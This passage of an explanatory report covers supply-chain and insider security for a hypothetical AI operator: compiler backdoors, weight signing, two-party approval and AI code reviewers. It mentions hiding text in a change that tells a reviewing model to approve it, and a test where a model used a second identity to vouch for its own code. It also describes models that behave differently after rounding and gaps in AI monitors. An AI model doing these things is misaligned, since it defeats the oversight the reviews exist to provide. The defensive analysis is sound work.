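The attacker could have added the script to the repository instead. SLSA's basic check is designed for adversaries who can't write to the source repository, but a maintainer can. Publishing the script would have increased the risk of discovery, but perhaps not by much, since nobody had questioned the two disguised test files already in the public repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins were taking about half a second too long.

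### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

The compiler may be harmful even if the source code is harmless and everyone can read it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Compilers are programs too, and developers normally compile a new version of a compiler with an older one.

Thompson described a compiler with two secret additions. One inserted a backdoor when the compiler compiled the login program. The other inserted both additions when it compiled a compiler. He could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, and anyone who compiled the clean source with the tampered compiler would still get a tampered compiler that inserted the login backdoor.

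Independent rebuilders can't detect a backdoor inserted by a tampered compiler if they all use that compiler. They will all produce the same backdoored program from clean source, and their provenance records will be accurate.

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, published a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and developed it further in his 2009 dissertation. Suppose Norbury wants to check compiler A, which its makers built by compiling A's source code with an earlier copy of A. To do this, Norbury needs a second, unrelated compiler, T.

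1. Compile A's source code with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B contain different machine code because different compilers translated them. But both came from the same source, so they should do the same job and produce the same output when they compile A's source. If A is clean, C will therefore be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's additions and T doesn't, B and C will be clean and C will differ from A.

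Wheeler showed that the method works in practice. C matched A for the C compiler in GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, and the method detected deliberate corruption in a Lisp compiler.

The method requires that T compile A's source correctly, that A's compilation give the same output every time, and that the computer running the comparison be uncompromised. T can have bugs or even backdoors, as long as none of them affects this particular compilation. An attacker would therefore have to tamper with both compilers in a coordinated way, and Norbury can make this harder by repeating the test with a third compiler. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

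### Inference software and containers

These methods apply only partly to the software that runs AI models. Anyone can compile an open-source inference server such as vLLM, but to get a matching hash they would need the same compilers and the same versions of many packages. The server also relies on the chip maker's math libraries, and NVIDIA publishes some of the most important ones, including cuBLAS and cuDNN, only as binaries. Outsiders can check NVIDIA's signature on these files but can't rebuild them. Diverse double-compiling requires source code, so outsiders can't use it on the closed parts of NVIDIA's GPU compiler either.

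Containers add some avoidable differences. A typical recipe installs the newest available packages, so it can give a different result a week later. Engineers can prevent these differences by specifying each package by its hash and setting all file dates to a fixed value. Norbury could then have two teams build its containers on separate systems and compare the results. The test would catch tampering on either build system, but not in a binary from Tarn or NVIDIA that both teams had copied into the container.

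### Why retraining can't check the weights

Weights are also the output of a build, with training data and code as the inputs. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can reproduce trained weights bit for bit, so a hash can't show whether the weights came from the procedure in their provenance record.

One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and small differences grow over a long training run. Even a second run without tampering would therefore produce different weights and a different hash.

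The cost would rule it out anyway. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. If Norbury's trillion-parameter model used all its parameters on each of 15 trillion tokens, training would take:

6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

One GPU doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 62 million hours. Ten thousand GPUs would need more than eight months, and the computation would cost about $125 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Norbury would also need the laboratory's training data, which it is unlikely to get.

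*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less computation than repeating the whole training run. The developer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A verifier then repeats selected parts of the training and accepts small differences in the results. This could suit an auditor whom the developer trusts with its secrets, but not an ordinary customer.

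Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent the ancestry of AI models, which may have several parents and pass through several organisations. The format seems a smaller problem than they suggest, since a provenance record can list any number of inputs. The greater difficulty is that nobody can confirm the list by repeating the steps that produced the model.

### What signing weights adds

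Norbury can still use a signature on the weights to detect a model that someone has replaced on a download site or in Norbury's own storage. In April 2025 Google and its partners released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models with Sigstore. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list, so a signature can also cover the settings and code that Arif and colleagues altered in their experiments. The check is practical even for a very large model, since hashing Norbury's 2 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes.

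Norbury also needs to know whose signature to expect. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on the sharing site Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. The uploaders could have added valid signatures to these models under their own names.

Few hard numbers exist on how common signing is. In 2025, NVIDIA began signing all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Batzolis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many models still reach users with no integrity check, partly because there are no widely adopted standards, but they did not estimate the proportion.

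The laboratory's signature stops matching as soon as Norbury's engineers convert the file, for example by rounding the weights. Rounding can also change what the model does. Batzolis and colleagues cite research on models that appear harmless at full precision but behave differently after rounding. Norbury would therefore need to test the converted model and sign it with its own key.

Converting a model between file formats, unlike training it, usually gives the same result each time, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. If this also holds for Norbury's rounding tool, a second engineer can repeat the conversion from the laboratory's signed file on a separate machine and compare the hashes. This lets Norbury check everything its own staff did to the file after the laboratory signed it, though not how the laboratory trained the model.

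## Two-party approval and the independence it needs

A second engineer can check Norbury's conversion of the weights by repeating it and comparing the hashes of the two files. Most of an operator's actions leave no hash to compare, so a company has to rely on a colleague's judgement. Under two-party approval, a sensitive action goes ahead only if a second authorised person consents to it. A compromised operator then needs either a compromised colleague or an honest one who consents without noticing anything wrong.

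### Missile keys, payments and key holders

The military version is called the two-person rule. In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers each have a launch key, and the slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another centre must also turn its keys before the missiles can launch. The US Air Force requires each of the two people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule is a check on whether the crews are carrying out a genuine order. It doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch without a second person's agreement.

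Banks use a version of two-party approval called maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, confirms it. The two don't have to act at the same time, so the checker has time to look up the account and the invoice.

A more general k-of-n scheme needs the consent of any k out of n key holders. For example, three of five keys must sign a change to Sigstore's root. A higher k makes misuse harder, and a larger n makes it easier to find enough people when some are ill or have lost their keys. Amazon's cloud business offers customers this kind of approval for operations such as opening a backup vault. The customer names the approvers and chooses how many must agree within a limited time.

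### How Anthropic controls access to weights

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called two-party control necessary for advanced AI and recommended it for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most capable models. Under the design it described, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access has to ask a coworker. By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the procedure for model weights:

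1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves they have it with them.
2. The employee writes a justification for the request.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time the employee makes it.
4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

The key stops someone who has stolen only a password. The second person can judge the written reason, and investigators can later compare it with what the employee did.

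Automatic expiry reduces the time a stolen account is immediately useful. Suppose each of Norbury's fifty people needs the weights for two hours a week. With standing access, their accounts could reach the weights for 50 × 8,760 = 438,000 hours a year. With access only on request, they could do so for 50 × 104 = 5,200 hours, or about 1.2% as much. A thief who takes over an account at a random moment will therefore usually have to request access, and a colleague can refuse.

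Missile crews work in pairs throughout, whereas Anthropic's second person approves only the start of access. Anthropic also monitors access to the weights, but it doesn't say the approver must watch what the employee does next. An engineer with an honest reason for an hour's access could still misuse it. Norbury could reduce this risk by having the second person approve a specific command, such as copying one named file to one named machine.

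In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the procedure also covered other sensitive resources, but it redacted some of the details. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) lists a reduction in the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. This suggests that some standing access remained three years after Anthropic recommended having none. Two-party approval does not restrict accounts with standing access, because they can be used without a new access request.

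### Code, prompts and signing keys

Norbury can apply the same rule to other actions. In each case the second person needs to see enough to make a real decision.

| Action | What the second person should see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Merging code | The exact lines that change | Long changes are tiring to read |
| Releasing software | The version, the source code and the build record | Nobody can read the finished binary |
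| Changing the system prompt | The old and new text side by side | The effect on the model is hard to predict |
| Using a signing key | The file's hash and the release it belongs to | A hash means nothing until someone recalculates it |
| Exempting a customer from a filter | The customer, the filter and an end date | Most such requests are routine |

Anthropic requires extra reviews of some code changes, makes particular teams responsible for critical files, and requires a cryptographic signature on each code change. Software also has to enforce the approval of changes to prompts, or someone can bypass it, as happened at xAI.

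Some actions should need only one person. If Norbury's assistant starts leaking customers' text, any engineer on duty should be able to switch it off. Requiring a second person's approval would protect against an operator who wants to disrupt the service, but it would also delay an honest engineer trying to limit the damage.

### The arithmetic for fifty people

The benefit of two-party approval depends heavily on whether the two people fail independently. Suppose each of Norbury's fifty authorised people has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. This and the other inputs below are illustrative, not measured.

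- At least one compromised: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%
- Exactly one compromised: 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 30.6%
- At least two compromised: 39.5% − 30.6% ≈ 8.9%

If any one person can copy the weights, the yearly risk is 39.5%. If copying them requires two people and honest colleagues never approve a bad request, the risk falls to 8.9%.

Honest colleagues do make mistakes. Suppose a lone compromised person gets an honest colleague's careless consent 30% of the time. The risk becomes:

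8.9% + 0.30 × 30.6% ≈ 18.1%

Finally, suppose there is a separate 2% chance that one tampered tool reaches everyone's laptop. The attacker would then control both sides of every approval. The combined risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.181) × (1 − 0.02) ≈ 19.7%

On these figures, two-party approval cuts the risk by about half, compared with more than three quarters in the simple calculation. The 8.9% figure is slightly too high for independent compromises, because two people compromised months apart, or by rival attackers, might never work together. The figure also does not account for a single attacker who deliberately targets two colleagues.

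The number of possible approvers matters as much as the number of approvals. If any of the fifty can approve for any other, Norbury has a 2-of-50 scheme, and an attacker can choose from 1,225 pairs of people. The next table compares alternatives, again with a 1% chance for each person and no careless consent.

| Who must agree | Chance that compromised people can do it alone |
|---|---|
| Any one of 50 | 39.5% |
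| Any two of 50 | 8.9% |
| One of 45 requesters and one of five separate approvers | 1.8% |
| Any three of 50 | 1.4% |
| Any two of ten | 0.4% |

Reducing the group from fifty people to ten helps more than requiring a third approval. Having five separate approvers also works well in theory, but each would handle ten times as many requests as when all fifty shared the work, and might read them less carefully.

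Norbury should also decide what happens after a refusal. If each colleague would carelessly approve a request 30% of the time, an attacker who can quietly ask three of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The approval system can prevent this if it picks the approver and alerts someone when an employee repeats a rejected request.

### Collusion and coercion

Nuclear sites, banks and armies have used two-person rules for much longer than AI companies have. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, collects cases in which such protections failed.

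The case closest to Norbury's is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves dressed as policemen went to the homes of two managers, took their families hostage and forced both men to help. They escaped with £26 million. The rule made the robbery harder, but thieves who knew it also knew they had to threaten two families. Neither manager was disloyal, so no background check would have identified them as a risk.

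According to Bunn and Sagan, conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most countries with weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. The 10% figure doesn't transfer directly to AI companies, and it may understate the problem under a two-party rule. An insider who can steal alone has no reason to recruit anyone, so conspiracies should make up a larger share of the remaining crimes once theft requires two people.

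Approvers can be too close to each other even if they aren't colluding. Someone may find it awkward to refuse a friend, and more awkward to refuse their own manager. Norbury could choose approvers from a different team, with a different manager, as long as they understand the work. Approvers in different cities would also be harder to coerce at the same time.

### Careless consent

An approver who sees hundreds of harmless requests learns that approving is nearly always right. Anthropic saw this happen with its own employees who used Claude Code, a programming tool that usually needs the user's agreement before it runs a command that isn't on their approved list. Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands were harmless and users had become less cautious. Most users also approved code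 changes and simple commands automatically.

Reviewers of automatic alarms can make the same mistake. While preparing tasks for training its models, Anthropic used automated monitors to flag flawed ones, and people reviewed each flag. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Too many requests would probably affect someone approving access to model weights in much the same way, although Anthropic's reviewers were not guarding against a malicious colleague.

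False alarms had a more dramatic effect at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences and set off several detectors. Bunn and Sagan report that a new alarm system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. The guards didn't investigate until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the building.

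Careful reviewers miss flaws too. In an experiment by Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013), 30 developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. Those flaws were ordinary mistakes, but someone who writes a harmful change on purpose can also disguise it. A reviewer's success with accidental bugs is therefore weak evidence that they would spot sabotage.

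Norbury can estimate its rate of careless consent by having someone submit harmless test requests that a careful approver should refuse. If approvers accepted 15 of 50, the estimated rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. With fifty people, that range corresponds to a total yearly risk of roughly 15% to 22%, not counting the risk from the tampered tool.

Such tests are useful only if the approvers don't know about them. For years, managers at the company that guarded Y-12 told their staff up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards received "outstanding" scores, and the company earned $2.2 million in bonuses for these exercises.

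### One person with two accounts

Software can check accounts and keys, but it can't directly check how many people are behind them. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, one attacker used two stolen tokens to start and approve the release, making it look as if two engineers had done so.

Physical keys make it harder for one attacker to obtain both approvals. An attacker on another continent can copy two tokens from a server but can't touch two devices in an office. The protection depends on how the company issues replacement keys. If the help desk will register a new key for anyone who calls with a convincing story, an attacker can obtain a second identity. An impostor hire can already pass as one legitimate party, and a group that places two impostors at the same company can give both approvals.

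One person can also use several identities outside companies. In the XZ Utils case, accounts that were probably fake pressed the tired maintainer to accept more help, which made the attacker's offer seem to address a widely shared complaint.

Automated accounts cause a similar problem. If two engineers at Norbury let AI agents handle their routine work, one agent may submit a request and the other may approve it before either engineer has read it. Norbury should accept approvals only from accounts that belong to named people, and require an action that an agent can't perform, such as touching a physical key.

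Two people with two physical keys may not be enough if their laptops are compromised. Touching a key usually proves that someone was there, but not what was on the screen. A tampered approval tool could show the second person a request to restart a server while submitting a request to copy the weights. This is why the 2% chance of a tampered tool in the calculation above applies however many people have to approve. Norbury could show the request on a separate device that runs different software, so that an attacker would have to compromise both the laptop and that device.

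### Exceptions for emergencies

Requiring two-party approval can delay an urgent fix when the service is down and only one engineer is available, so most companies allow exceptions. LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule for urgent fixes just before the October attack. In its 2025 security report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, but did not specify which controls had them.

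An exception is most dangerous when insiders can predict it. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian institute where staff leaving a store of weapons-grade material had to pass two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian. Work in the building next door set off the more sensitive American detector every Thursday, so the institute turned it off on those days, and every insider knew which day to choose for a theft.

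Norbury can limit the damage by allowing exceptions only for actions it can undo. One engineer could restart a server or restore yesterday's system prompt alone, provided the system immediately alerts other people and someone reviews the action the next morning. Copying the weights should always need two people's approval, since a review can't bring back a stolen copy, and fixing an outage rarely requires moving the weights off the protected network.

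### People who control the approval system

Two-party approval depends on who maintains the list of approvers and the software that enforces the rule. An administrator who can add an approver account, use it to approve a request and then delete the account doesn't need a second person. An account with enough privileges can also override the rule, as the LiteLLM attacker did with the protection on the release code.

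Security staff also know where the gaps are. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, worked in counterintelligence and searched the bureau's database for his name to see if anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong monitoring of the people who know most about an organisation's defences against insiders.

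For Norbury, this means applying the approval rule to changes in the approval system. Adding an approver, shortening the list of protected actions or switching off a check should need a second person's approval, preferably from outside the team that runs the system. A record of these changes should go somewhere the administrators can't edit. A chief executive who can dismiss both approvers may still be able to get both to consent, much as the two-person rule for missile crews doesn't protect against a reckless president.

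### Sagan's argument about extra guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could backfire. Engineers often add spare components so that a system keeps working when one fails, and extra guards look like a similar precaution. Sagan gave three reasons why the comparison can mislead:

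- Common-mode error: an added component can bring down the whole system. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Each new guard might likewise be working for the attackers.
- Social shirking: people take less care when they believe that others will do the job.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard's chance falls to zero. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) objected that nobody had data to support these numbers. He showed that the result changes completely if each extra guard instead multiplies every guard's chance by 0.85 or 0.95.

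If each of n guards independently has a chance e of stopping an attack, and one success is enough, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The three assumptions then give these results:

| Guards | Individual chance falls by 15 points each time | Multiplied by 0.85 each time | Multiplied by 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
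| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard improves security in all three columns, but the results start to disagree at the third guard. Bunn considered the multiplying models more plausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't find that each guard's effectiveness drops to nothing. He proposed measuring the real effect with mock attacks.

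Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, called redundancy "of little relevance" to nuclear security and preferred an approach based on assessing risks. One of his objections was that a spare engine can do the whole job alone, but a single guard may not be able to. This objection is weaker for approvals, because a single approver can stop an action by refusing. Sagan's argument may therefore fit software reviews better than it fits the armed guards he wrote about.

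Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation. The simulated government hires guards whenever security seems too low, but its capacity to supervise them stays the same. Security improves at first and then declines, because each hire adds a possible infiltrator and also makes infiltration easier. Shirking makes this problem worse, while overcompensation doesn't cause a decline but leaves the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not how large the effects are in practice, because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume the strength of each one.

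Bunn's reply is the most useful one for two-party approval. It points out that extra guards can make a two-person rule possible, because a site with too few staff has to leave some people alone with critical tasks. Norbury can add a person in two ways. If it lets more people approve requests, an attacker has more targets, and Sagan's warning about infiltrators applies. If it requires another person's consent, the attacker has to get past one more check, and the main danger is shirking.

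The earlier figures suggest how much shirking it would take to cancel the benefit of a third person. With two-party approval and a 30% rate of careless consent, the yearly risk was 18.1%. With three-party approval, the attacker needs two consents besides their own, and the risk is:

P(at least 3) + c × P(exactly 2) + c² × P(exactly 1) = 1.4% + 7.6% × c + 30.6% × c²

Here c is the chance that an honest approver consents carelessly. If c stays at 30%, the risk falls to about 6.4%. The third person stops helping only if c rises to about 63%, so honest approvers would have to be twice as careless because they knew someone else was also checking. This is possible, particularly if the last approver can see that two colleagues have already agreed. Norbury could hide each decision until all the approvers have made theirs.

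### A model as the second reviewer

AI systems can read code changes faster than people can, and they don't get bored. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to changes that a colleague had already approved. In April 2026 Anthropic listed AI-assisted code reviews among the measures that can block an action, and by August it had automated pre-merge reviews of infrastructure code.

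Claude also wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, according to the company's August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted in a news story on Webull. The same family of models therefore often both writes and reviews the code.

The best published figures come from a related system that checks Claude Code's actions after the fact. In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for harmful behaviour in employees' sessions, most of which presumably ran the newer Opus 4.6. In tests, Opus 4.5 caught 91% of 187 simulated sessions with subtle attacks, all 37 in a second set, and 98% of 46 in a third. These good results don't show how well it would detect sabotage by a model as capable as itself, because older and weaker models had produced at least some of the test material.

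The supervisor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second Claude model discarded common false alarms, but the researchers had not tested this filter in the same way. Claude then summarised the remaining flags, and one human researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. If the models all missed the same problem, that researcher might never see evidence of it.

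Whether a model counts as a second party depends on the threat:

| Source of the harmful change | Does review by the same model add an independent check? |
|---|---|
| An operator who wrote it by hand | Yes, if the operator can't change the reviewer's instructions |
| An operator who had the model write it | Partly, because the model may share mistakes with its own code |
| Hidden behaviour in the model's weights | No, because the reviewer has the same weights |
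| A tampered inference server | No, and a different model on the same server wouldn't help |

Even in the first case, the operator can test draft after draft on a private copy of the same model and submit only one that it accepts, which they couldn't do with a colleague. If each new draft had an independent 9% chance of getting through, the operator would need about 11 attempts on average, and nobody else would see the failures. The operator can also hide text in the change that tells the reviewing model to approve it.

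Giving the reviewer a different name or account doesn't make it independent. In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model used a second identity to vouch for its own code change, according to the institute's description, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

A model from another developer, running on a separate server, would be a better second reviewer for Norbury. It would have different weights, and a tampered version of Tarn's program couldn't alter its answers. The two models might still make similar mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data. The people who submit the code also shouldn't be able to edit the second model's instructions.

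The safest way to use such a reviewer is to let it block a change but not let its approval replace a person's. The worst it can then do directly is delay good changes or miss a bad one that the human would have had to catch anyway. It could still weaken human review indirectly, because people who see a model's approval may read less carefully. Norbury could test for this by giving the same kinds of flawed changes to two groups of reviewers and showing one group the model's verdict first.

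## Whether what was approved is what runs

Two honest, attentive approvers protect Norbury only if its machines carry out the action they approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on AI agents, treats it as a basic condition that an approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. This is hard to ensure because an approver usually sees one file or command, while the action may read dozens of other files.

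### A permission in a second file

Suppose Norbury deploys its assistant with a file called deploy.yml. The file runs Terraform, a program that creates the cloud machines, storage and permissions described in a folder of text files. One of those files, main.tf, loads another, modules/iam/main.tf, which lists what the assistant's servers may do in Norbury's cloud account.

1. An engineer asks to deploy. A colleague reads deploy.yml and approves it, and the approval system stores the file's hash.
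2. Before the deployment starts, someone adds a few lines to modules/iam/main.tf that let the servers overwrite the stored weights.
3. The system hashes deploy.yml again, finds that it matches, and starts the deployment.
4. The deployment runs Terraform, which loads main.tf and the edited modules/iam/main.tf and grants the new permission.

The attacker needed only permission to edit modules/iam/main.tf, which engineers outside the fifty might well have. Nobody forged an approval or changed the approved file.

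The example follows one in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026), which also reports two such edits on local copies of real public projects. One gave a server role write access to storage it could previously only read. The other changed a single line in a settings file, lowering the number of people who had to approve a high-risk change from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both. The second edit is especially relevant to Norbury because it would turn off two-party approval.

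The attack needs a gap between approval and execution. Some deployment jobs fetch the newest code on a branch after the reviewer approves, and AI agents may run an approved command later in a session. The gap is longest for a standing approval, such as a rule that lets an agent repeat a command for weeks without asking. According to Hossen, such rules in Claude Code and Codex match the command's text and record no file contents.

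### Sound and exact approvals

An approval binds a file if it records the file's hash, so that any later change to the file shows. Hossen defines the authority set of a task, A(R, t), as all the files in repository R that task t is configured to read. It includes the file presented for approval and every file reached from it through references. If S is the set of files that an approval binds, then:

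- The approval is sound if S contains every file in A(R, t).
- It is exact if S equals A(R, t).

In Norbury's example, the authority set has three files. An approval that binds only deploy.yml is unsound, and one that binds all three is exact. One that also binds the project's README is sound but not exact, so correcting a typo in the README would cancel it. Terraform loads every configuration file in a folder, so an attacker could add a new file instead of editing an existing one. A sound approval therefore has to bind the list of files in each such folder as well as their contents.

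### How often the other files change

Hossen examined the history of 20 public repositories to find out how much approving a single file misses. Each repository had one file that someone might present for approval, usually an automated workflow, and an authority set of 2 to 44 files that Hossen's audit had checked reference by reference. The history covered 5,251 commits (recorded snapshots of a whole repository).

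Of these commits, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of the 542 (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so checking its hash would not have detected the change. All of these changes were made during ordinary development.

The 95% interval runs from 35.6% to 70.6%, based on resampling whole repositories because commits in the same repository tend to resemble each other. It is wide partly because one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits. Without that repository, the share is 43.6%. The share also varied by kind of project. It was 145 of 184 for files that control where and how software is deployed, but 1 of 24 for programs that generate workflow files.

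The sample doesn't represent software projects in general. Hossen searched for code that used particular ways of referring to other files, and kept only cases in which the approved file did so. The audit also excluded seven candidates because their authority sets couldn't be completed, and these may have been the most complicated. The results therefore don't show how many deployments have this weakness. They also count every change equally, whether it fixes a comment or grants a new permission.

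The 54.6% figure matters most for standing approvals, which last through many commits. It is also not the chance that an attack succeeds. If Norbury runs a deployment two minutes after approving it, an unrelated edit is unlikely to fall in between, though an attacker can time an edit to land then.

### The cost in repeated approvals

The same history shows how often each type of standing approval would have needed renewal.

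| What the approval records | When it is sound | Renewals in 5,251 commits |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | Never, if the command reads any file in the repository | 0 |
| The hash of one file | If the run reads no other file | 246 |
| One hash calculated over a set of files | If the set includes every file the run reads | 542, if the set is exact |
| The hash of a manifest, which lists files and their hashes | If the list is complete and the checker verifies each entry | 542, if the list is exact |
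| A whole commit | Always | 5,251 |

Binding the exact set means renewing the approval on about one commit in ten, twice as often as binding one file. The 296 extra renewals are for commits that binding one file misses. The rate ranges from 20 of 1,034 commits for policy programs to 131 of 277 for reusable workflow steps. Norbury might accept the first rate, but at the second its approvers would get a request for nearly half of all commits and could become careless.

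A manifest requires about the same resources as a set, but people can read and review it. However, someone has to update it whenever a listed file changes.

Tying an approval to the whole commit is the simplest choice for a single deployment, because nobody has to work out which files matter. GitHub recommends in its security guidance that a job waiting for approval fetch a fixed commit instead of a branch, since an attacker could submit harmless code and replace it after the approval. NVIDIA made a similar change after the security firm BoostSecurity reported a flaw in how NVIDIA approved tests of outsiders' code. The approving comment now has to name an exact commit, according to BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors*. This method doesn't suit a standing approval, which would end at the next commit.

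### Agents that list the files themselves

Somebody has to name the files in the set. AI agents already describe many of the actions that people approve, so Hossen tested whether they could name the files too. In June 2026, Codex (GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off) and Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) each produced approval records for four tasks, with eight attempts per task. Two of the 64 runs didn't count because the agent had read an old reference list, leaving 62 runs.

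The agents' records covered every audited file in 59 of the 62 runs, but usually listed extra files too. Only 24 records were exact, or 40 if the correct answer for one task is the whole folder that its deployment tool opens.

One of the three failures was a formatting error that a checker would have rejected. The other two were more serious because Claude Code's records of a Terraform deployment left out all 42 Terraform files. Both records contained a correct hash of the five files they did cover, so a checker would have accepted them and then missed any change to the permissions.

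Claude Code bound four different sets of files in eight attempts at this task, with identical files and instructions each time. Codex bound the right set every time. Newer models may be more consistent, but a checker still couldn't tell from the record whether the list was complete. At Norbury, the agent may also be working through a compromised operator's account, in which case the attacker would choose which files the approval covers.

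Asking the agents whether one file was enough didn't help either. They answered no in 44 of the 48 runs where the task depended on other files, but also in 15 of the 16 runs where it didn't.

### Checking and running the same snapshot

Hossen recommends that the checker calculate the hash itself and treat an agent's list only as a proposal. The list should come from a source the checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of what it read, a manifest that people have reviewed, or a rule that covers entire folders. Folder rules are easy to write but can miss a file stored elsewhere, which would have happened in two of the three tasks with several files. The machine also has to run the snapshot the checker examined, because if it fetches the files again, someone could have changed them since the check.

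Terraform can already do much of this. *Create a Terraform plan*, a tutorial from Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, describes how an engineer can save a plan that lists every change Terraform would make and includes a snapshot of the configuration. A colleague can read the list, and Terraform later makes only those changes, even on a different machine. An edit to modules/iam/main.tf before the plan is saved would appear in the list as a new permission, and an edit after the approval would not affect the approved deployment.

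Norbury would still have to protect the plan file. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats supplying a saved plan as approval and doesn't ask again. Someone who replaced the file after the review could therefore make Terraform carry out different changes, unless Norbury's system compared the file's hash with that of the reviewed plan. The file can also contain passwords in plain text, so few people should have access to it.

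### Packages, cloud settings and other gaps

Hashing the files in a repository doesn't cover what the run downloads from elsewhere. Terraform's lock file records the versions and hashes of its plugins, but not the versions of external configuration modules. For those, according to HashiCorp's *Dependency Lock File*, Terraform installs the newest version that the configuration permits. Norbury can prevent unexpected version changes by requiring an exact version of each module.

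Automated workflows have the same problem with the outside components they call, as users of Trivy found when attackers moved its version tags. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to make a workflow fail unless it identifies each component by a full commit hash (GitHub, 2025). But those components may call others that can still change. GitHub (2026) therefore planned a lock that also covers these indirect dependencies, and a public preview of the file format was available by October.

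The same approved files can also have a different effect if the cloud account has changed, for example because an administrator edited a permission by hand. A saved plan helps because it records the state it was based on. An answer in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that Terraform gives each new version of its state record a higher number and compares the numbers before applying a plan. But a change made directly in the cloud doesn't update that record until Terraform next checks the account, so the comparison could miss it. Saved plans also omit the values of environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the machine it runs on.

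Even with a complete list of files, an approver may not know what will happen. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that an approval record can name a command accurately but omit effects of what it triggers, such as writing files or contacting a server.

### Google's check before a program starts

An admission check examines a program at the moment someone tries to start it. Google applies one to Borg, the system that runs its services, which launches more than four billion containers a week according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the steps by which the check connects reviewed code to a running program:

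1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews the code.
2. A locked-down build system compiles it and signs a provenance record.
3. An engineer asks Borg to start the program with a particular configuration.
4. Borg checks the program and configuration against the policy for that service.
5. If they comply, Borg starts the program and gives it a certificate, which it needs to prove its identity to other services and obtain their data.

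Step 4 applies even if the engineer has permission to deploy. By default, the configuration must go through the same review as the code, so an operator can't start an approved program with unapproved settings. Changes to the policy need review as well. A similar check might have blocked the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt, but only if xAI delivered the prompt as part of a deployment. If a running service fetches its prompt from a database, edits to the prompt don't go through an admission check.

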